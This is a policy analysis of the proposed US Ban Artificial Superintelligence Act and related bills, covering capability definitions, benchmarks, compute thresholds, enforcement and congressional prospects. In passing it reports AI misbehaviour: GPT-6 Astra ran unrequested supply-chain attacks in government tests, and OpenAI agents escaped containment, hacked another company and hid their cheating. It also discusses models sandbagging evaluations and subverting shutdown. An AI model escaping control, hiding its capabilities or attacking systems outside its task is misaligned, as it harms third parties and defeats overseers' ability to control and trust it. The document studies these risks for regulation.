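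The loose definition of "artificial superintelligence" in S. 2938 is workable because few of the bill's provisions depend on it. The bill's duties apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever those systems can do. The term matters only to the Energy Department's testing programme, which would help Congress judge whether AI could reach that level and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation. The wording matters more in the Sanders-Casar bill, where a similar definition would determine whether someone could go to prison for up to 20 years.

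### Which humans, and how many domains?

None of the three definitions specifies which humans AI should be compared with. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors defined artificial general intelligence by comparison with "a well-educated adult", as summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from August 2026, describes a much stricter standard, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" fits both standards, although a system could exceed the well-educated adult in most subjects long before it met the stricter one.

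A law that forbids AI from exceeding people in "most domains" needs a list of domains, and how the drafter divides that list can change whether a model is legal. Suppose the law lists ten domains and a model exceeds people in five, including mathematics. The model is legal because five out of ten is not most. If the drafter had split mathematics into calculation and proof, and the model exceeded people in both, it would lead in six out of eleven and be illegal. Counting tasks instead of domains makes the problem worse, since anyone can divide a task into smaller ones.

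The clause about easy modification covers models that could reach the forbidden level with little further work. Such work can take very little extra compute, as did the refinement that produced the gains on the GSM8K mathematics test. Without the clause, a developer could stop just below the forbidden level and leave the last step to its customers. A statute that includes the clause has to define "easily", perhaps as a sum of money or a share of the original training compute.

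The test of power over humanity has also changed. In the 3 September summary, disempowerment could include "undermining" the US government, which might cover a system good at propaganda or at breaking into federal computers. The later description mentions only overthrowing the government.

News accounts of the bill's text also differ from the sponsors' description. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) says the system must be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) uses the phrase "plan and execute". Under that wording, the system apparently must be able to do both, so a program that designed a lethal virus for a terrorist, who then planned the attack and released it, might fall outside the definition. The sponsors'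 shorter phrase, "sufficient capabilities to destroy", would cover it more easily.

### Would GPT-6 Astra already be illegal?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The model's uneven results make it a good test case for a legal limit on capability.

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's working information.

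There is also evidence of dangerous behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

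| Wording | Case for covering Astra | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches people across a broad range (3 September) | Strong results in mathematics and in unfamiliar environments | A comparison group and a meaning for "broad" |
| Exceeds people in most domains (23 September) | Far better at mathematics than most adults | A list of domains, and results on each |
| Can destroy or disempower humanity | Unrequested attacks in simulation | Any test of the whole ability |
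| All three characteristics (S. 2938) | Some evidence of broad ability | Evidence of sustained autonomy and of self-modification that escapes control |

The first wording is the most likely to cover Astra already. If the comparison is with an ordinary adult, it might also cover weaker and older models. The second is harder to satisfy, and ARC-AGI-3 cannot show that a machine satisfies it, because people can solve everything in the test and a perfect score would show only that the machine has matched them.

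A law has to define the "system" because changing the software around the same trained model raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. A clause covering easily modified systems would presumably count the higher score. A definition limited to what the system "exhibits" leaves a court to decide which software is part of the system.

Nobody can test directly whether an AI could overthrow a government, so evaluators would have to infer it from narrower skills such as hacking, persuasion and acquiring money. They would also need to decide whether to assess one copy of a model or many working together, since one copy might be harmless when a thousand cooperating copies are not. In July 2026 over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The published definitions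 do not settle whether the "AI system" is a single copy or the whole group.

The obstacle to current AI systems meeting the definition in S. 2938 is its autonomy condition, which requires a system to work effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that OpenAI's research agents still needed human intervention in over half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours. The bill does not specify whether eight hours is a long stretch. The self-modification condition is easier to meet than it looks, because an AI need only "potentially exhibit" an ability that "could plausibly" circumvent human control.

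### Precursor characteristics and lists of forbidden abilities

A statute can prohibit specific abilities instead of a level of general intelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill partly takes this approach. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

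Accounts of the bill differ on the list's legal effect. Roll Call describes a ban. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. According to the sponsors' one-page summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. A ban would make some existing models unlawful at once, whereas a duty to remove a capability would give the developer a chance to fix the model.

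A ban on the capacity to deceive would cover almost every chatbot, because a model that can write convincing dialogue for a swindler can write deceptive text. The definition of "scheming behavior" in S. 2938 is a better starting point because it covers conduct rather than capacity, and only deception of the system's designers or operators, for example by hiding the system's true capabilities. The July agents seem to meet this definition. Axios reports that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

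The same bill also shows how an item on a list can be defined too broadly. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would cover a chatbot that answers in French after its operator has asked for English. That breadth is tolerable when officials are collecting incident data, but it would be absurd in a criminal offence.

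"Uplift" needs a baseline. A drafter could define it as

uplift = chance of success with the AI − chance of success without it

A law that limits uplift, meaning how much an AI improves people's success at a dangerous task, would have to specify who is attempting the task, what other sources they have and how large an improvement is too much, because even a university textbook helps someone who knows nothing. If novices succeed in 5% of attempts at a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one when they have ordinary internet access, and in 15% with the AI, the uplift is ten percentage points. Experts using the same model might gain almost nothing, or far more than the novices.

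Self-improvement is similarly hard to define in law. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If a statute used those words, a company might avoid the ban by having one employee approve each step. ControlAI's rule that AI should not improve other AI would prevent this, but it would also cover ordinary coding assistants.

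A list is still easier to test than "human cognitive performance", and developers can work on removing a named ability. Its main weakness is that it covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Adding a general definition of superintelligence could cover the others, but it would also reintroduce vagueness.

### What a developer can know before training

Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so authorities enforcing a ban on developing superintelligence might identify an offence only after a developer has built the dangerous system. The Sanders-Casar bill provides for supervised destruction of such systems, but this may come too late if a system can disempower humanity.

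Testing during the run reduces this problem. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds and can test each one. If the legal limit is K on some scale, and the model gains at most g points between tests, the developer has to stop at K − g. For example, with a limit of 100 points and gains of up to 4 between tests, training must stop at 96. More frequent tests reduce this margin, but sudden jumps in ability, like GPT-3's in arithmetic, make g hard to estimate.

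Another reply is to punish the attempt. The bill would penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its prohibitions, so prosecutors would not need to wait for a finished superintelligence. But attempt normally depends on intent. If a company publicly aimed to build superintelligence, its statements would be evidence against it, while a company that did the same work but described it as building a better office assistant would be harder to convict.

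Uncertainty about what counts as an offence is also unfair to developers, and American courts can refuse to enforce criminal laws that are too vague to follow. A legislature could limit punishment to people who knew that their system had exceeded the capability limit. That rule alone would reward companies for not testing their systems, so the law would also have to require tests.

Requiring permission in advance deals with more of the problem. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, according to Roll Call, companies would submit plans to the new department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Even a manager who does not know whether a planned model will be superintelligent will know whether the department has approved it. Officials would make the vague judgement about superintelligence, and they could ask questions and attach conditions before anyone risks prison.

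Britain's embryo law treats the primitive streak as having appeared by day 14. A capability statute could similarly treat a system as forbidden once it passes a stated test score or amount of compute. But the link between a test score and the power to disempower humanity is much less certain than the timing of the primitive streak, which researchers can observe and which is fairly regular.

### Tests that saturate

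A legislature that had named FrontierMath Tier 4 or ARC-AGI-3 in a bill could have found the test nearly useless by the time the bill passed. When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Fourteen months later Astra had almost a full score. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster on the standard harness. The best was about 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026, and Astra reached 62.7% in September.

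A legal limit can still rely on a test that later models saturate. If the limit is a score of 50%, officials need the test to be accurate around 50%, and it doesn't matter that later models would all score 100%. Saturation is the greatest problem for limits on superintelligence, because those limits lie above the human level. People write most test questions and check the answers, so a system that equals the best experts and one that far surpasses them could both get full scores.

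Tests also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. A correction on that scale could move a model's score across a legal limit even if the model itself had not changed.

The usual remedy is an index that combines many tests, with new ones replacing those that models have mastered. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale. Its version would focus on risky abilities and include some private tests that companies cannot train for. Officials could then replace a test that had become too easy without asking the legislature to amend the act. But whoever chose the new tests would have some control over what the law forbids.

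### Models that underperform

A company facing a capability limit has a reason to make its models look weaker. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might train them to underperform on tests of AI research, which is known as sandbagging. A model could also hide an ability of its own accord, which S. 2938 lists as a form of scheming.

The project thinks officials could probably tell if a company had deliberately made its model underperform. They could fine-tune the model on research tasks, since a little extra training should bring out an ability it already has. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to fail. S. 2938 would give officials much of the access this requires, including access to a model's parameters, code and training data. It also calls for blind evaluations and for testers as skilled as sophisticated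 attackers.

These methods are better at proving that a model has an ability than at proving that it lacks one, because a low score after the extra training may mean only that the testers used the wrong method. A statute could require developers to make a serious effort to bring out the forbidden abilities and treat the best result as the model's level. It would still have to define a serious effort, or the company that tested most carefully would face the strictest limit.

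### A score for general intelligence

The definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors is the most developed attempt to turn "human-level" into a number. It takes its structure from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. It adapts human tests to ten areas of cognition and combines the results into an AGI score from 0 to 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 58%. Models did well in mathematics, reading and writing but scored near zero on storing long-term memories, so they had to relearn the context in every conversation.

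This method usefully gives a legislature both a comparison group and a list of domains, but an average score can hide a system's strengths in individual domains. If the ten areas count equally, a system with full marks in nine and none in long-term memory scores 90%. It falls short of general intelligence on this scale, although it equals a well-educated adult in nearly every domain and may far exceed one in several. Under the wording of 23 September, a system that exceeded people in those nine would be superintelligent.

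The scale also ends at the human level, so a law could use 100% to ban general intelligence but couldn't use the scale to set a separate, higher limit for superintelligence. The scale is meant to measure how closely AI resembles human cognition rather than how dangerous it is. A model with poor long-term memory could still be excellent at designing pathogens.

### A panel's finding

An expert panel can consider evidence that no score captures. The board in the Sanders-Casar bill would only advise the department, but a legislature could let a panel make the decision. The AI Futures Project describes such a system, with outside assessors who have the same access to a company as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from the company's work over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. The project gives 1% a month as an example of a limit on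 that average.

That figure is less strict than it looks. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the combined risk would be about 42%:

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

The project acknowledges that this figure is far higher than in aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project chose it as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

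An average of opinions is also a poor way to set the boundary of a crime. If three equally weighted assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.3% and 4%, the average is 1.5%, and the company is over the limit even though two of the three assessors put it well below. The project warns that companies might pressure assessors and that a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A panel seems better suited to granting or refusing permission, with reasons that a court can review, than to deciding after the fact whether someone has committed an offence.

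### Compute as a stand-in

The Sanders-Casar bill resorts to a computation threshold for its temporary pause. According to Stan, the section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This is the same figure the European Union uses and a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938.

A model cannot change the count of operations used to train it by underperforming, but better software lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the bill needs its separate prohibition. The compute threshold and capability tests work best in sequence. Developers who exceed the threshold would have to apply for permission, and the regulator would use tests for listed abilities to decide what to refuse. The general ban on superintelligence would then matter mainly for systems that escaped both.

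### Only older models for AI research

One proposal would restrict models by age instead of capability. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies be allowed to use an AI model in AI research only if it finished training at least some number of months earlier, perhaps nine. Companies could still train more capable models and sell access to them, but could not use the newest ones to build their successors.

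The capability gap depends on how fast the field is moving. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency three- to tenfold, effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year, and a model nine months behind the frontier has about 8 to 19 times less effective compute. If automated research raised that growth to 1,000-fold a year, the nine-month gap would be nearly 180-fold. The rule therefore becomes stricter as progress accelerates, without anyone having to measure capability. The project argues that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should object less to the rule, because they would expect it to change little.

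The delay would also postpone when an AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its goals. The public could use a model before its developer used it for research, which would give society more time to respond.

The project also considered a direct capability limit, which it calls more complicated. Companies could use only models below a certain index score for AI research. A fixed cutoff would have to be fairly high to be feasible in one country alone. At the extreme, a government could forbid any use of AI in AI research.

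Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which the project thinks they could learn to do with practice. The project would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. A model's age could also be disputed. If a company fine-tunes a year-old model today, the nine months should start again, because otherwise a model with new capabilities could still count as old. But the same rule would penalise a small security fix. New software around an old model could also make it much more capable without further training, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

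## What would the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act do?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set a permanent ceiling on AI capability, by banning superintelligence, and a temporary ceiling on training compute. A licensing system would replace the compute ceiling once a new federal department was ready.

| Provision | What it covers | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | Developing or deploying artificial superintelligence | Permanently |
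| Pause | Developing systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Until the department is fully staffed and has issued rules |
| Licensing | Companies that build or sell such systems | From the end of the pause, with no reported end date |

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, attributes the 10^25 figure to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, but a court would go by the act's wording.

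### The permanent ban

The ban would apply to any "person or entity" and cover both developing and deploying superintelligence, so a company could not lawfully build such a system even if it kept it in a laboratory. The draft treaties with a limit of 10^24 operations would allow superintelligence once people could build it safely. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, mentions no such exception. A developer with a convincing proof of safety would apparently have to ask Congress to repeal the ban.

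The sponsors' releases leave unclear whether the bill also bans dangerous abilities short of superintelligence or only requires their removal. The 3 September release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders included systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the permanent ban. In the later release, the new department would supervise the removal of that ability. Casar says in the later release that the bill would "immediately halt" the capacity of AI to develop biochemical weapons, or to develop new AI in place of humans. An immediate halt could apply before the department existed to supervise any removal.

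Because a US statute cannot stop a foreign government from building superintelligence, the bill would make it US policy to seek bans elsewhere through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. The domestic pause would apply even without such agreements. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

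### The pause at 10^25 operations

The pause would start immediately. Its limit is 10^25 operations, half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers would have to stop work on any new model that uses that much compute or more. The cluster that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would reach the limit in about 18 days. A run as large as the largest of 2025, at 50 times the limit, would reach it after 2% of its work, or two days into a 100-day run. The company could face penalties even earlier because they also cover attempts, and starting a run of that size with the intention of finishing it looks like an attempt from the first hour.

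Smaller training runs would remain lawful unless one of the capability bans applied. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which is far more capable than the original GPT-4, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. During the pause, a developer could use 2.6 times as much compute and stay below the threshold. The pause would therefore limit training runs to roughly the scale of 2023, but developers could still build models more capable than those of 2023.

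The same gap would grow during a long pause. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency, developers below the compute threshold could match the largest models of 2025 after about 1.7 years. If the department took two years to open, this might happen before it had reviewed any models. Even after it opened, these developers might not need its permission, because the licensing system, like the pause, covers only "advanced" AI.

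Sanders and Casar present the pause as a way to hold companies to their promises. In their 3 September release, they cite 2025 statements by Meta and OpenAI that they would stop development if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Those promises depended on how dangerous a company's own models were, whereas the pause would apply to every developer above the threshold, including one whose model had passed all its safety tests.

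### How the pause would end, or fail to end

Because the department must both be fully staffed and have set clear rules, the pause ends on the later of two dates:

end of pause = max(date of full staffing, date of the rules)

If the department filled its posts after 18 months and issued its rules after 30, the pause would last 30 months. If it issued the rules on time but never filled its posts, the pause would never end.

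The staffing condition is stricter than the sponsors' own description. The sponsors say in both press releases that the regulator has to be "up and running", with clear rules and a process for reviewing models, but Scripps News and Stan both report that it has to be "fully staffed". Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so a literal reading of "fully staffed" could keep the pause in force for years after the department had begun work. A drafter could avoid this by setting a minimum number of staff, or by having a particular official certify that the department was ready.

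Even on a sensible reading, several things could prolong the pause. Congress has to fund the department, the president has to nominate a secretary, and the Senate has to confirm the nominee. The staff then have to write rules for a technology that changes within months, and companies or campaigners may challenge those rules in court. If a company sued over overdue rules, a judge might order the department to finish them, but could not order the Senate to confirm a secretary.

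A president who wants the pause to continue could nominate nobody. Congress could pass a law to end the pause, but the president could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. A president with the support of slightly more than a third of either chamber could therefore maintain the pause for a whole term.

Under this bill, the largest training runs could not resume until the government had built a new federal regulator, unless Congress changed the law. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded department, even though they normally benefit when a regulator is short of money and staff. President Trump, whom Common Dreams quotes as telling the UN General Assembly that he was "not going to stifle growth" in AI, would have to choose between building the regulator and leaving those runs paused.

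Conversely, a president who wanted training to resume quickly could create a small department, declare its few posts filled and issue short rules that are clear but permissive. How well the bill protects against this would depend on how precisely it specifies what the rules must contain and on who could challenge them.

### The department, the charter and the approvals

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet-level department, like the Departments of Energy and Defense. It would monitor frontier AI systems from development to use, and a board of experts would give it scientific and technical advice.

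After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter, which works as a licence for the company. The company would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities. It would also need to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

10^25 would then be the threshold at which training needs the government's permission, as in ControlAI's licensing scheme. The department could still make it a ceiling by granting no charters or rejecting every plan.

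The last requirement applies to public release, but a company can use a powerful model without releasing it. It might have thousands of copies working on the next model while the public version awaited approval. The department's monitoring would cover this internal use, and the bill's restrictions on AI that builds AI might forbid it. But if the bill required formal approval only before public release, officials would have to notice the internal use and intervene. They would decide earlier if the bill required approval before any large-scale use, inside or outside the company.

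### Destroying a forbidden system

The department would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. In practice, officials would have to find and delete every copy of the model's parameters. Deleting the copies in the company's main data centre would achieve little if an employee or a thief had another. A copy can fit on one ordinary hard drive, since a model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes.

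The company could also repeat the training run if it kept the code and data, although that would take time and a large cluster. Scripps News reports that companies could have to surrender their "technology" for destruction. That word might cover code and data, which would make rebuilding harder, but the engineers would still know how they had built the system.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

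People who violate either the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The two offences could differ greatly in seriousness. One manager might approve a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations for a harmless translation model, while another might deliberately build a system that can overthrow the government. If the same maximum sentence applies to both, the judge would have to distinguish between them at sentencing. The Los Angeles Times reports that the 20-year maximum applies "in some cases", so the Act may treat the two offences differently.

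Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, which describes the bill as announced on 3 September, defines this as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Scripps News, writing after the bill's text came out, says the company would lose its charter and surrender its technology.

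Losing a federal AI charter and being dissolved would have much the same effect on a start-up that only develops AI, but very different effects on Google. Losing the charter would end Google's work on advanced AI but leave its search engine and other businesses, whereas dissolution would end the whole company. Prosecutors and judges might hesitate to dissolve a company on which millions of people depend, and the threat of dissolution would be a weak deterrent if nobody expected the government to carry it out.

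The threat of losing a charter would also have no effect at the start of the pause, because no company would have one yet. Federal prosecutors could still bring criminal charges, but the department meant to inspect companies would not exist, so prosecutors would have to learn about a secret training run from chip records, subpoenas or employees.

### Models that already exist

GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and the leading models since then all exceed the threshold. Casar told reporters that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", and also said the bill would not pause all AI systems. A pause on *development* would most naturally leave finished models in use. But the sponsors' 23 September release and 3 September summary do not mention existing models, so how the act treats several cases depends on its exact wording.

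The pause could affect a model that a company has finished but not yet released, depending on what "development" means. If it means training, the company could release the model during the pause without the approval that later models would need. If it includes preparing a model for release, the company would have to wait. A similar question arises when the pause ends, because a model already on sale might need approval to stay on the market.

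The act is harder to apply to continued training. A company might discover that its model helps users break into computer networks, and want to fine-tune it to refuse. The extra training might take less than a thousandth of the original compute. If the act counts the original training too, as the European Commission does for its threshold, the pause would prevent this fix. If the act counts only new training, the company could make the fix, but it could also train its most capable model for up to 10^25 more operations, perhaps several times over.

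A narrow exception would probably work better than either rule. It could permit changes that remove a dangerous ability or fix a security flaw, and forbid changes meant to make the model more capable. Somebody would have to check which changes qualify, but the department meant to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities would not yet be open.

### Research, government use and the number itself

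Most university research uses far less than 10^25 operations and would continue. Safety researchers who need to retrain the largest models would have the same problem as a company that wants to repair one. If the restrictions on AI that builds AI cover programs that merely help a student write training code, they could affect even small projects.

The sponsors' 23 September release and 3 September summary do not mention an exception for the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, but the ban might still not bind them. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, unless the context shows otherwise. The words "or entity" might be broad enough to include it, but a clause naming federal agencies and their contractors would be much safer, because without one the government might claim to be exempt.

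Those two documents also leave open whether the new department could change the 10^25 figure. With that power, it could raise the figure to 10^27 and let most large training runs resume before it had met either condition for ending the pause, or lower it to 10^24 and make previously lawful training a crime. If only Congress could change the figure, the department could respond to better software only through its capability bans. It would be safer to fix the figure for the length of the pause and let the department adjust it only afterwards, when a change would affect who needed permission to train but would not by itself forbid anyone from training.

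## Has any legislature seriously considered a ceiling?

The US Congress has a bill before it that would ban superintelligence and temporarily cap training compute. As of early December 2026, the bill was still in the committees that first received it. One way to judge how seriously a legislature takes a proposal is to see how many of these steps it has completed:

1. A member introduces a bill with a full text.
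2. Other members sign it as cosponsors.
3. A committee holds a hearing on it.
4. The committee votes to send it to the full chamber.
5. The full chamber votes on it.
6. It becomes law.

The first two steps are weak evidence. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and the chamber routinely refers it to a committee. The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill is H.R. 10538, and Congress numbers bills roughly in order, so representatives had introduced more than ten thousand others since January 2025. A hearing is stronger evidence because a committee has to spend scarce time on it. Votes are stronger still because members take a public position that opponents can use against them.

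| Bill | Introduced | What it would restrict | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | September 2026 | Superintelligence, permanently; training with 10^25 operations or more, for a time | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 2025 | No amount of training; testing duties above 10^26 operations | Lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
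| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | March 2026 | Construction of new data centres | Lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616) | December 2024 | No amount of training; federal review of the largest models | Lapsed in January 2025 |

A Congress lasts two years, and every bill that has not become law before it ends lapses. Sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bill gets a new number and they have to gather cosponsors again. Introducing a bill can mean little. Senator Mitt Romney, for example, introduced S. 5616 about two weeks before he retired and that Congress ended.

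### The Sanders-Casar bill in committee

Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among the House bill's original backers.

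*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reported on 2 December that the bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

The text clarifies some points the sponsors' press releases left open. According to The Standard, the House version would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, or deploying one that was still unreleased. The new department's secretary would also adjust the 10^25 threshold every year.

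### Who supports it and who does not

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which gives the bill a base of support among progressive Democrats.

Some employees of AI companies have also endorsed it. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, but that he was not speaking for his employer.

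These endorsements show that some people inside the leading companies want the law to stop work their employers are pursuing, but not that the companies agree. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts the bill with OpenAI's idea of gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve. If written into law, OpenAI's idea would be a rising capability ceiling. The bill has no mechanism for relaxing its ban, so the two sides disagree about whether superintelligence should ever become lawful and about who should decide when.

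The bill also lacks the support of at least one group that worries about superintelligence. According to Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement that the sponsors "deserve credit" for pushing Congress to act, but he did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had urged Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, to reach an enforceable and verifiable agreement on AI. His refusal to endorse the ban matters more than opposition from a group that sees no danger, because a sponsor of a ban would normally expect support from an organisation like his.

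The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, rejects the whole bill. In a statement of 3 September, ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake", because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. That objection applies better to the pause than to the ban. A pause at 10^25 operations would stop new large models, even those far from superintelligence, including any useful in medicine. To make the case against the ban, ITIF would have to argue that these benefits require superintelligence, or that officials would apply the definition too broadly. Casar told reporters that he too was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

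President Trump's opposition is the most important, because he can veto any bill that reaches him. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams reported. He was also announcing that his government would use "super intelligence" as its new name for AI in general, and he seemed unaware that the word has a narrower meaning. The remark is good evidence that he opposes restraints on AI, but weaker evidence that he has considered and rejected a ban on systems that surpass people.

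His formal policy is consistent with this. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. The Sanders-Casar bill would require approval before release even after its pause ends.

In an Associated Press interview in the Los Angeles Times, Sanders said that Trump has "very little understanding" of the issue and is mainly concerned about the economic effects of a slowdown. Sanders answers the objection that China would continue alone by noting that President Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union despite his anti-communism. The comparison supports seeking an agreement with China, but it gives less support to a domestic pause that would begin before such an agreement existed.

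### After the November midterms

The sponsors had said in September that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won the midterm elections. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The next day, Ansari wrote on X that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda from its first day in control, as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reported. One user replied that he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider, because medical research using AI might save his life.

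On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. No vote followed, and the declaration had no legal effect because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) presents the speech as part of a political plan for the 2028 presidential election. Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Abdul El-Sayed, who will then join the Senate for Michigan, has backed similar proposals.

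The change of majority makes the third step much easier. Democrats will lead the committees and decide which bills get a vote. However, the two people best placed to push the bill will not control the committees that received it:

- Sanders is set to chair the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to Gioino. He could hold hearings there on AI and jobs, but the bill went to the Commerce Committee, and a hearing in his own committee would not move it forward.
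- Ansari sits on two subcommittees of House Oversight, the committee that received H.R. 10538, but led neither at the time of the election. The committee's presumptive chair, Robert Garcia, summed up his plans for 2027 as "Lawyer up", which suggests that investigations will compete with legislation for its time.

Democrats also disagree about how far to go. In the week Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had just ordered his state to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times lists both governors' measures among those of possible presidential candidates. Democrats who want to look serious about AI can therefore support one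 of several measures short of a ban.

The later steps are harder. Senate rules have long required 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on most bills, so a simple majority does not guarantee a final vote. Trump could then veto the bill. It is very unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind or enough Republicans join the Democrats to override him. A hearing needs neither his signature nor 60 votes, so it is a fair test of how much the Democratic leadership wants the bill. If the party controls both chambers throughout 2027 and neither committee holds a hearing, that would be strong evidence that support for a ceiling has not spread beyond the party's progressive wing.

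### Neighbouring bills with broader support

S. 2938, the testing bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has had sponsors from both parties from the start. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican like Hawley, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) noted that she chaired a subcommittee of the Commerce Committee, which had the bill, and said this might be enough to get it considered. It also warned that AI industry opposition could stop the bill.

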